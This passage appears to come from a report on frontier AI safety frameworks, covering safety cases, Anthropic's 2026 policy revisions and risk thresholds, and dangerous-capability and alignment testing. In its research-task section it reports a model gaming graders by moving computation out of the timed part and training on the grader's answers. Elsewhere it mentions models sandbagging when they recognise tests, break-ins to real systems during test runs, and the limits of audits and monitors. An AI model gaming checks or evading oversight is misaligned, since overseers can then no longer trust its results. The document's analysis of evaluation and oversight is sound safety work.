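OpenAI had fixed only the trigger in advance. It worked out what the trigger would require while under the commercial pressure that advance conditions are meant to avoid. OpenAI could reasonably answer that the rule only required it to specify safeguards, which it did, and that detailed safeguards written in 2025 would have been guesses about a model nobody had seen.

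### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It consists of a claim, evidence, and an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and rail have long written safety cases.

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model with enough biological knowledge to help someone make a weapon. The developer might claim that the release will not significantly raise a novice's chance of making one. It might argue that a novice would need help with many steps, that the model refuses most such requests, that a classifier blocks most of the rest, and that staff close suspicious accounts before anyone has collected enough answers. The evidence would include tests of each safeguard and records of how quickly staff respond.

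A safety case can fail even when all its evidence is correct. If a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and a classifier also catches 90% of them, the developer might argue that only 1% get past both (10% × 10%). That holds only if the two safeguards fail independently. If the requests that get past the model also get past the classifier, the true figure is 10%. Testing each safeguard alone would give the same results in both cases, so a reviewer has to check the developer's reasoning as well as the test results.

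OpenAI lists claims that could support such a case. A developer might argue against the risk of misuse by claiming that users can't extract the dangerous help, that monitoring will catch them before they do unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. It might argue against the risk of a model misbehaving on its own by claiming that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, that it reliably follows instructions or good values, that overseers would stop it, or that it has no means of causing the harm.

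A threshold rule is simpler than a safety case. If a test shows that a model has a certain ability, the developer must take certain precautions. Outsiders can check whether it did so, and employees can point to the rule when a manager wants to hurry. But the rule can require precautions that turn out to be useless, or miss a danger that the test did not measure. A safety case can take account of new dangers and new combinations of safeguards, but its value depends on who judges it, and the developer usually writes the argument, chooses the evidence and decides whether the result is convincing.

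Google DeepMind combines the two methods by requiring a safety case once a model reaches a critical capability level. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) extended this requirement from public launches to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Staff build safeguards, try to break them and estimate the remaining risk, considering how many people will have access and how often similar models have caused harm. A governance body must approve the safety case before deployment, and staff may revise it afterwards if incidents undermine it. Google DeepMind admits that these assessments often involve subjective analysis. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the update but calls its governance section thin and says the process still relies on the company's own judgement.

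Since October 2024, Anthropic has been moving from fixed rules towards arguments made for each model. Its first policy relied on tests chosen in advance. Because such tests might miss new risks or raise false alarms, the second policy required the company to argue that each model was far enough below the capability thresholds. This argument is short when a model clearly lacks the relevant ability. When the developer can no longer show that, it has to argue from its safeguards or the model's behaviour, which is much harder.

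### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, replaced this with two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The second covers what it thinks the whole industry should do, including much stronger security against theft by governments. Anthropic says it cannot unilaterally commit to following the second list. If it falls short, it must report the gap but need not stop. It still has a firm duty to delay only in certain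 situations defined by what competitors are doing.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. This left it with a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act.

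Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the later protections might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would set the pace and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

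#### Risk reports

In place of the old promise, Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. For each danger, the report sets out how harm could occur, what the models can do, how they tend to behave, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. If Anthropic thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, it must say so, even if the model adds little to the risk from rival models. The report ends with a risk-benefit determination, in which Anthropic says whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and why.

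Specialists inside the company draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy. They must send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the trust that oversees it. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously.

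The policy sets no maximum risk and no method for comparing benefits with risks. As the invented example of a rare catastrophe showed, the decision can depend on a probability that nobody can measure. With a risk-benefit determination, two executives of a company that profits from the release can settle the decision by choosing an estimate of that probability. A rule that required certain protections whatever the benefits would at least prevent large but uncertain profits from outweighing a catastrophe whose probability is hard to measure. But a published determination lets outsiders see and dispute which benefits the company counted and how it reasoned. A fixed rule can hide similar judgements in the decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

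Timing also limits the determination's effect, because risk reports are published on a regular schedule and one may appear months after a model's release. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not require the analysis to include a new determination about benefits.

The rewrite also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding public goals against which Anthropic grades its own progress. One early goal was to launch ambitious research projects on security. In April 2026, little more than five weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it had launched them, and it replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects. Starting a project is easy to verify but proves little about safety, so the later goals will be a better test of the method.

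#### The dispute over the promise

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise that others had relied on, and the Future of Life Institute recommends that the company reverse changes it made in version 3.0 of its policy. The accusation is serious because Anthropic wanted others to rely on the policy. Its chief executive presented it at the 2023 summit, and the company hoped that rivals would match it, which they had more reason to do if they believed Anthropic would really stop. The same belief may have led employees to join the company and lawmakers to see less need for strict rules.

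A promise to pause is most valuable when pausing would hurt the company that made it. If the company withdraws the promise as that moment approaches, the people who relied on it lose almost as much as if the company had broken it later. Anthropic says it foresaw this difficulty when it wrote the first policy, recognising that it would probably be unable to meet some of the later requirements alone. It hoped that governments would be ready to help by then, but it promised to pause even if they weren't.

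Anthropic replies that it always described the policy as a living document. It announced the change and made it before reaching the higher levels. It could have kept the wording of the promise by defining level 4 so loosely that any company would meet it, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and in its current policy it adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

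Calling the policy a living document answers the accusation of breach only in a narrow sense. People can't rely much on a promise that a company may withdraw once it becomes expensive, and any company is free to pause without promising to. The argument about careless rivals is stronger, since a pause that leaves the world less safe would serve nobody. But it rests on a forecast. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it could have kept the pledge until a rival forced the choice. The best reply is that a company would probably write a worse policy in the middle of such a crisis than a year before it. The episode mainly shows that a voluntary promise guarantees little when the company that made it can also change it.

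### When definitions move

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some revision is unavoidable, because a definition written years ahead will not fit every model that appears. One can tell a clarification from a weakening by applying the old and new wording to hypothetical models. If both give the same result for every plausible model, the change is a clarification. If the new wording lets through a model that the old wording would have caught, the rule is weaker, though there may still be a good reason for the change.

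Anthropic's threshold for automated research has changed several times. Until February 2026, the lower of its two thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic dropped this threshold in version 3.0 of its policy, two weeks after judging, with some difficulty, that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of it. The current threshold requires either a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. A model that could do all the work of a junior researcher but not that of senior ones would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

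Judged by the threshold alone, the rule became weaker just as models were getting close to it, but a fair comparison must also include the precautions attached to the threshold. Crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Risk reports must now cover that risk for any widely used model that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage, even if it cannot replace a junior researcher, so this duty may apply earlier than before.

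The definition of acceleration then changed twice. In version 3.0 Anthropic wrote of compressing two years of progress into one, which readers could take to mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April it chose the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity could achieve much less, since progress also depends on other things, such as computing power. The threshold therefore rose for anyone who had taken the earlier wording to mean productivity. Anthropic called the revision mostly a clarification but acknowledged some changes of substance.

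In the July revision, Anthropic decided that AI progress crosses the threshold only if it is twice as fast as both the pace expected without AI and the fastest sustained pace of the past. Suppose progress never exceeded 10 units a year before AI contributed much to research. Other sources of progress then decline, so that the pace would fall to 5 units without AI tools, but the tools keep it at 10. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before, so it does not cross the threshold. It would have to reach 20 units to do so.

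The reason fits the danger Anthropic has in mind, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and a constant pace is not evidence of that. But in this example the company would depend on AI for half its progress, which gives a misaligned model many opportunities for sabotage whether or not the pace is rising. The policy covers that risk under a separate threshold. Crossing the self-improvement threshold also makes outside review compulsory for heavily redacted risk reports, so a narrower definition can postpone that requirement.

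In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, saying that it wanted to track the danger more closely. The revision made the threshold narrower in one respect and wider in another. The old threshold, introduced in March 2025, covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. The new one covers models that a well-funded team could use in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit, and so complete the whole path from design to use of a weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19. A model that halved a state programme's working time but could not replace the specialist might have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one. A model that let a private group with a few million dollars and some recent PhDs do without the specialist would cross the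 new threshold, but the old wording did not mention such groups. Whether the revision is stricter or looser overall therefore depends on which of these two models is more likely to appear.

Press reports can make a change in how a developer assesses risk look like a change in how much risk it accepts. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously refused to release anything above medium risk. However, the old limit applied to the score after safeguards, so a model with dangerous abilities and strong safeguards could have scored medium and been released. OpenAI now classifies the model's abilities separately and then judges whether the safeguards are good enough, so the same model would be rated "High" and could still be released. This change did not necessarily lower the standard. Removing persuasion from the framework did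 lower it, because the new framework no longer restricts a model whose only dangerous ability is persuasion, as the old one would have. OpenAI justified the removal by saying that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that society as a whole had to deal with much of the problem.

Revisions can also make a framework stricter. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added tracked levels to its framework, extending it to cover models that could cause significant harm, though not the most severe harm. One level applies when a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out a significant loss of human control. Google DeepMind must then reassess the risk periodically, including the risk from using the model internally.

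## Testing for dangerous abilities

Conditions set in advance help only if a developer can tell whether a model meets them, so developers test new models for the dangerous abilities their frameworks cover.

### What failure and success show

A rule-out test measures a skill that a model would need to be dangerous. For example, a model that can't write a working program of a few hundred lines can't take over the work of AI researchers, so failure at that task rules out that danger. Success proves much less, because programming is only one part of research.

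Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has some dangerous ability. It chooses a test that a dangerous model would fail 2% of the time and a harmless model 80%. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 0.3%. If the developer tests carelessly, so that even a dangerous model would fail half the time and a harmless one 90%, a failure lowers the chance only to about 6%. A test also loses its value once it is saturated, meaning that almost every model passes. If dangerous models pass 99% of the time and harmless ones 95%, a pass leaves the chance at about 10%.

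A model's failure on a test is therefore reassuring only if the developer tried to draw out its full ability. For its April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used versions that would not refuse dangerous requests, gave them software tools, rewrote its prompts after studying failures, and in its automated biology tests reported the best score from several versions. Such choices can matter more than the difference between two generations of models. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to speed up a piece of code, the model made it 190 times faster with the standard software setup and 427 times faster with an experimental one. The newer Mythos Preview reached 399 times with the standard setup. Anthropic also found a bug that had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could normally process at once. Tests can also understate a model's ability if it recognises that it is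 being tested and deliberately underperforms.

Success on a test is good evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that the model will cause harm. For that, someone must want to misuse the model, get past its safeguards, obtain any materials needed and avoid being caught. Test conditions may also be easier than real ones.

Developers use four main kinds of test. Question sets are cheap and quick to repeat, but they mostly measure knowledge. Agent tasks give a model tools and a goal to test whether it can carry out work, although automatic scoring favours problems with clear answers. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model and judge how its help compares with a colleague's. They can notice flaws that no scoring rule covers, but the result is a matter of opinion. Uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who don't. These trials come closest to measuring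 what a release would add, but most are small because they are slow and expensive.

### Biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The lower covers helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the higher covers novel weapons. In April 2026, Anthropic set a mark for each of its main biology tests and compared Mythos Preview's results with those marks.

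| Test | Anthropic's mark | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.574 |
| Two long virology tasks for agents | 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Expert red-teaming, for novel weapons | A third of the experts give the top rating | None did |
| Biologists writing a laboratory protocol | Fewer than 1.8 fatal errors on average | 4.3 |
| Biologists planning a catastrophe | One plan that is workable and owes much to the model | None |

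The model passed the thresholds for questions and agent tasks but missed those that depended on expert judgement or on work with people. The protocols that biologists wrote with its help still contained about four errors each, any of which would have ruined the work. A developer who looked only at the question set might have concluded that the model was a better virologist than the experts.

More than a dozen specialists took part in the red-teaming. Their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Anthropic had chosen that rating as a sign of ability at the lower threshold. The experts said the model could compress weeks of reading across several fields into one session, but it tended to suggest complicated methods over simple ones and stated guesses as confidently as established facts. Several found that it helped most where the user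 knew least, but one warned that people may fail to notice errors outside their own field.

The protocol trial also shows that small trials are noisy. Biologists with PhDs had up to 16 hours to write instructions for making a known virus. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 fatal errors, the ten with the older Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and the ten with Opus 4.5, the oldest model, averaged 5.6. The Opus 4.5 group may have done better than the Opus 4.6 group because it could spread the 16 hours over four days instead of three. A difference of one error therefore means little, and Mythos Preview's lower average is only moderately strong evidence of progress. Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 fatal errors over five attempts, which suggests that the biologists contributed little to the written result.

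Making a weapon takes practical laboratory skill as well as a written protocol. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is the most realistic evidence here, and it counts against the idea that good answers from a model quickly make beginners capable in the laboratory.

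However, a trial of this size can easily miss a real effect. Suppose half the novices had a model, and 5% of the others finished the work. If the models doubled that rate to 10%, we would expect about eight successes in the group with models and four in the other, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The models were also more than a year old by late 2026. And because the participants were novices, the trial provides evidence about the threshold for known weapons but almost none about whether a model could replace a leading specialist in a well-funded team.

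Anthropic's judgement on novel weapons depended partly on how it interpreted its own threshold. In April, it acknowledged that a very literal reading already covered Mythos Preview and many other models, because they made expert teams more productive in general. Anthropic took the threshold to mean something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, and reworded it the next month.

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, it called its decision that the model fell short "a much less clear judgment" than before. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold but could not replace rare experts. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for that decision and noted that the decision depended on tests that take a lot of human work.

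In November, Anthropic again judged that a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, fell short of the higher threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Of the 32 participants who wrote reports with the model's help in two exercises, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the reports, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered.

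The time saved had nearly doubled, but feasibility remained poor. These results are compatible because a model can save weeks of reading without being able to choose a plan that works. The low feasibility scores are the better reason for thinking that the model can't replace a specialist, since much of a specialist's job is choosing well. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it. He also doubted that these methods would give advance warning of a model that overcame the remaining weaknesses. That doubt is reasonable because a project held up by one hard step can suddenly become possible once a model can do that step.

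### Attacks on software

In cybersecurity, the usual tests were contests in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic took from the Cybench collection, in each of ten attempts. A perfect score doesn't show how much more a model can do, and Anthropic concluded that the test was no longer informative enough about leading models.

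The model performed well above that minimum on real software. It found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and could turn many of them into working attacks. On CyberGym, which uses 1,507 known flaws in real open-source programs, it reproduced 83%, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6.

Tests on real software can mislead as well. In Anthropic's Firefox test, nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed them, the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better. Sonnet had apparently recognised the two flaws as promising and used up attempts on them, but couldn't exploit them. The average score therefore depended partly on which flaws the testers included.

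Outside testers had Mythos Preview attack private practice networks with typical weaknesses, such as outdated programs and reused passwords. It was the first model to complete one of these attacks from start to finish. It also completed a simulated attack on a company network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a network that imitated industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a well-configured sandbox. The practice networks had no active defenders, so the successes show only that the model could attack small, poorly protected organisations by itself.

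The model's failures are weaker evidence than its successes, because the testers stopped it after a fixed number of tokens, while its results were still improving. With more tokens, it might have completed some of the attacks it failed. Results obtained under a time or token limit are therefore lower bounds on what a model can do. A developer that rules out a dangerous ability because of such a failure assumes that real attackers have the same limit, but a determined attacker may use more time or tokens than the testers did.

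Later models improved on these results, though Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page reports that the November model scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, and rediscovered 89.6% of a set of known flaws, up from 78.3%. The page also gives a CyScenarioBench score of 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but the two companies' scores come from different tasks, so they don't show which model is better.

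The most serious finding in this area came from OpenAI, which at first could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity and later confirmed that it did. A low score on one test does not necessarily conflict with that finding. R&D World reports that Astra legitimately solved 1.3% of OpenAI's samples in a simulated version of ExploitGym, a test of turning flaws into attacks. At that rate, an attacker would expect one success in 77 attempts.

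### The automated-research judgement of April 2026

Anthropic concluded in April that Mythos Preview could neither replace its research staff nor double the pace of AI progress, and so had not crossed the threshold for automated research. But it said it was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model. Almost every objective test had stopped being informative, so the company had to rely on weaker evidence.

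#### Research tasks and a staff survey

Anthropic's rule-out tests were short research tasks, scored by how long a skilled person would need to match the result. One task was to speed up the training of a language model. A fourfold speedup counted as four to eight hours of human work, and Mythos Preview achieved an almost 52-fold speedup. The model passed the eight-hour mark on every task, and the 40-hour mark on two of the three tasks that had one. Anthropic therefore stopped using the tasks as evidence that a model was below the threshold.

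High scores also required more checking. In one task, Mythos Preview moved most of the computation out of the part the testers timed. In another, it found the answers the grader would use and trained on them. Anthropic threw out these runs and had people check the best scores. The remaining results showed great skill at short, well-defined problems but could not show whether the model could run a research programme.

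Anthropic then surveyed 18 employees. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on its supporting software. A model that can't replace a junior employee can't replace the whole research staff, so the question can be used to rule out that part of the threshold. The question is much less useful for the other part, because a model can speed up research without replacing anybody.

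The survey also covered only 18 people. If they were a random sample, one positive answer would be consistent with anywhere from under 1% to about 27% of all staff agreeing. Anthropic suspected that discussing the positive answers with the respondents would have reduced their number, as it had with the previous model, but it didn't hold those discussions this time. Discussing only the positive answers would have biased the result downwards anyway. In May, METR (2026) found similar problems in Anthropic's February risk report. It thought the survey in that report provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing the small sample, the survey's framing and earlier research showing that people judge such questions poorly.

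#### A steeper trend

Anthropic also looked for acceleration in its models' overall ability. It used scores from about 300 models on hundreds of tests to estimate the difficulty of each test and place each model on an index of ability. It then drew one line through its best models up to a chosen date and another through its best models after that date, and divided the second slope by the first. If the index rose by 10 points a year before the date and 20 points a year afterwards, the result would be 2.

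Anthropic tried dividing the line at three different dates, and the result ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. Progress had clearly sped up, but the size of the increase depended heavily on the date chosen. Each line passed through only a few models, and few of the tests were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. The choice of tests also affected the index.

This was also meant as a rule-out test. If overall progress had not accelerated, AI could hardly have been accelerating it. But progress had accelerated, so Anthropic needed evidence about the cause. It gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace.

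#### Four reasons

Anthropic traced the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers. The people involved confirmed in interviews that they had made those advances without much help from the weaker models of the time. This is Anthropic's most direct evidence about what caused the bend, and if it is true, it largely settles the question. But the company kept the details secret to protect its research and shared more of them only with outside reviewers, so the public cannot check this evidence.

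Anthropic also argued that the trend up to Mythos Preview's release can't show the model's own effect on research, because staff built it with the help of earlier models. This is correct, and it means the index can reveal a model's effect on research only after staff have used the model to build its successors. But it doesn't show that Mythos Preview is below the threshold.

Anthropic staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company estimated that productivity would have to increase about 40-fold for AI progress to double, because researchers must also test promising ideas in large experiments.

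In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gets a much lower figure from a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the pace of software improvement grows with the square root of labour. If labour becomes four times as productive, software improves twice as fast. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, training efficiency would then rise ninefold instead of threefold, while computing power would still rise threefold, for a total gain of 27-fold, or one and a half normal years' progress. To reach the 81-fold gain of a doubled pace, software would have to improve three times as fast, which would require labour to be nine times as productive.

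A fourfold gain in productivity falls short on either estimate, so this part of Anthropic's case succeeds. The estimates differ on how far short it falls. Productivity still had to rise a further tenfold by Anthropic's estimate, but only a little more than twofold under Cotra's assumptions.

Anthropic investigated several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution was real but smaller than it first seemed or different from what was claimed, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's idea. Anthropic acknowledged that it looked mainly at positive claims, which biases the check. Correcting exaggerated successes can only lower the estimate of what AI contributed, so the company would also need to look for contributions that staff had overlooked.

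#### The deciding judgement

Anthropic's main reason was instead that, in its staff's daily use, the model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer reached this view by talking to employees and watching their work. As examples of the model's weaknesses, Anthropic described a tutorial full of factual errors and an optimisation task after which the model ran about 160 further experiments, many of which reran the same code to try to get a lucky measurement.

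Such examples make it believable that Mythos Preview could not replace a good researcher, but they don't show how often it failed or how much time it saved when it succeeded. Outside testers also found both strengths and weaknesses. On an unpublished research problem, the model rediscovered four of five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. An experienced engineer might have needed up to a week to find and test them. But the testers also found that the model drew overconfident conclusions and was poor at judging which ideas were good. They had severely limited its time, so its score was again a lower bound.

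Anthropic used evidence about whether AI could replace researchers to draw a conclusion about how much it could accelerate research. It assumed that AI was unlikely to double the pace of progress unless it could replace many senior researchers or had extreme and obvious specialised skills. METR had objected that the February report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. The later evidence supports METR's objection.

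### Automated research since April

In June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was well below the level of its human engineers and that the model's abilities followed the expected trend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, applied the new definition of acceleration adopted in July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled.

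In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a different measure, the share of research and development that AI leads. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Claude did none of the measured work entirely by itself.

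The increase is too large to dismiss, but the 26% figure does not measure how much faster research became. If it were a share of working time, and Claude made those tasks instantaneous while everything else took as long as before, research would speed up by about 35% (1 ÷ 0.74). The actual speedup could be larger, because AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, or smaller, because people still had to supervise the tasks Claude led. Using Claude to judge its own contribution also risks shared errors, so the estimate would be more convincing if people checked a random sample of the ratings.

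METR came closer to measuring speed. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate from Anthropic's index was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

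The uncertainty is larger than that interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The tasks mostly had clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

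These estimates are very close to the threshold that Anthropic revised in July. The first condition requires progress at twice the best past pace, and progress was 1.9 times the earlier pace. The second requires progress to be twice as fast as it would have been without AI. If AI caused 80% of the 0.9 increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18 times the earlier pace, and actual progress was only 1.6 times as fast as that. The central estimates therefore favour Anthropic, but they are uncertain enough that the true values could satisfy both conditions.

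METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the review that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra also reports that Anthropic's staff informally estimated a twelvefold productivity gain from the latest internal models. In the simple model above, that gain is more than enough to double progress, but Anthropic estimated in April that doubling would require a 40-fold gain. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

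A few days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the threshold did not apply. Mowshowitz accepted the decision on biological weapons but rejected this one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he points out that Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 and then about 1.7 in its recent system cards. Because the estimates are rising so quickly, a decision that depends on the difference between 1.9 and 2 may be out of date within weeks.

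The decision also depends on whether a developer must show that a model has reached a threshold or that it hasn't. With Claude Opus 4, Muse Spark 1.1 and Astra, developers took precautions once they could no longer rule out that the model had reached a threshold. For automated research, Anthropic's rule-out tasks had saturated by April and its index had shown acceleration, but the company still treated the threshold as uncrossed because its leaders judged that the model fell short. By November, the public evidence could no longer rule out that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, though it did not prove it. That would have been enough to require stronger precautions under the standard Anthropic applied to Opus 4.

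## Testing how the model behaves

A model that can break into computers is much safer to release if it never does so without permission. Developers therefore test what a model tends to do (its propensities) as well as what it can do, and they call the propensity tests an alignment assessment.

### How developers assess behaviour

Much of the testing consists of automated audits. One AI model, the auditor, invents a situation, writes an imaginary user's messages, and makes up the results when the tested model uses a tool, such as a web browser. Another model then grades the transcript. In one set of audits, Anthropic ran 12 scenarios five times each, and a grader rated from 1 to 10 how far the tested model twisted evidence to justify its actions. Audits are cheap to run, and they are safe because everything in them is simulated. But the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, so audits are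 better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use.

Developers also review how their own staff use a model in real work. Before it released Claude Mythos Preview to partners, Anthropic collected informal reports from staff and used automated monitors to check records of their sessions. Real work is more varied than the scenarios auditors invent, but reviewers can miss things even in records they have. When Anthropic searched transcripts of its hacking tests in July 2026 for break-ins to real systems, it overlooked a set that contained one. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The wider search found no other case as severe.

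A third source of evidence is the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes to produce each word. One of Anthropic's tools turns these numbers into a paragraph of English. Another measures how closely they resemble the activity that usually comes before a particular word. Such tools might reveal something the model leaves out of its written reasoning, but the English paragraphs can be wrong. Anthropic trusts these paragraphs less than the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, although the reasoning and answers can also be incomplete or dishonest.

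After an incident, researchers can also edit one fact in the transcript and let the model continue from that point many times. If the model then behaves differently, the edited fact probably mattered.

### What a low rate of bad behaviour supports

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in each of n independent tests. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. With 10,000 tests, that chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.0003. A developer that sees no failures in 10,000 tests can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. In general, the 95% upper limit is about 3 ÷ n.

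If people use the model 10 million times a day, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 means 3,000 failures a day. To bring the upper limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure. A single failure in 10,000 tests would raise the limit only from 3 to about 4.7 in 10,000, so what the model did in that one case may matter more than the change in the estimated rate.

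The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, which they often aren't. If a model passed all 60 runs of Anthropic's 12 scenarios, the limit would be about 5%. But if the five runs of each scenario always gave the same result, the developer would effectively have only 12 tests, and the limit would be about 22%.

Testing how a model behaves assumes that the tests resemble actual use. Suppose one session in 10,000 puts a model in a situation where it does something destructive 82% of the time, and it behaves perfectly in all the others. Ten thousand ordinary test sessions would have a 44% chance of showing no failure, yet 10 million sessions a day would produce about 820 destructive acts daily. A developer that thought of the situation could find the problem with a handful of tests, but thinking of it is harder than testing for it.

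*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's July search of 141,006 test runs found six that involved break-ins to real systems. A random check of 10,000 of those runs would have had a 64% chance of missing all six.

A low rate therefore supports the claim that a model seldom misbehaves in situations like those tested. That may be enough when the bad behaviour is a rude answer, since a company can tolerate 3,000 rude answers in 10 million, but not when it is deleting a customer's records.

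### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the model look either safer or more dangerous in an alignment assessment than it really is. The model may behave unusually well because it suspects someone is checking its conduct, or it may do things it would not do to real people because it thinks the people around it are imaginary. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), measured both effects.

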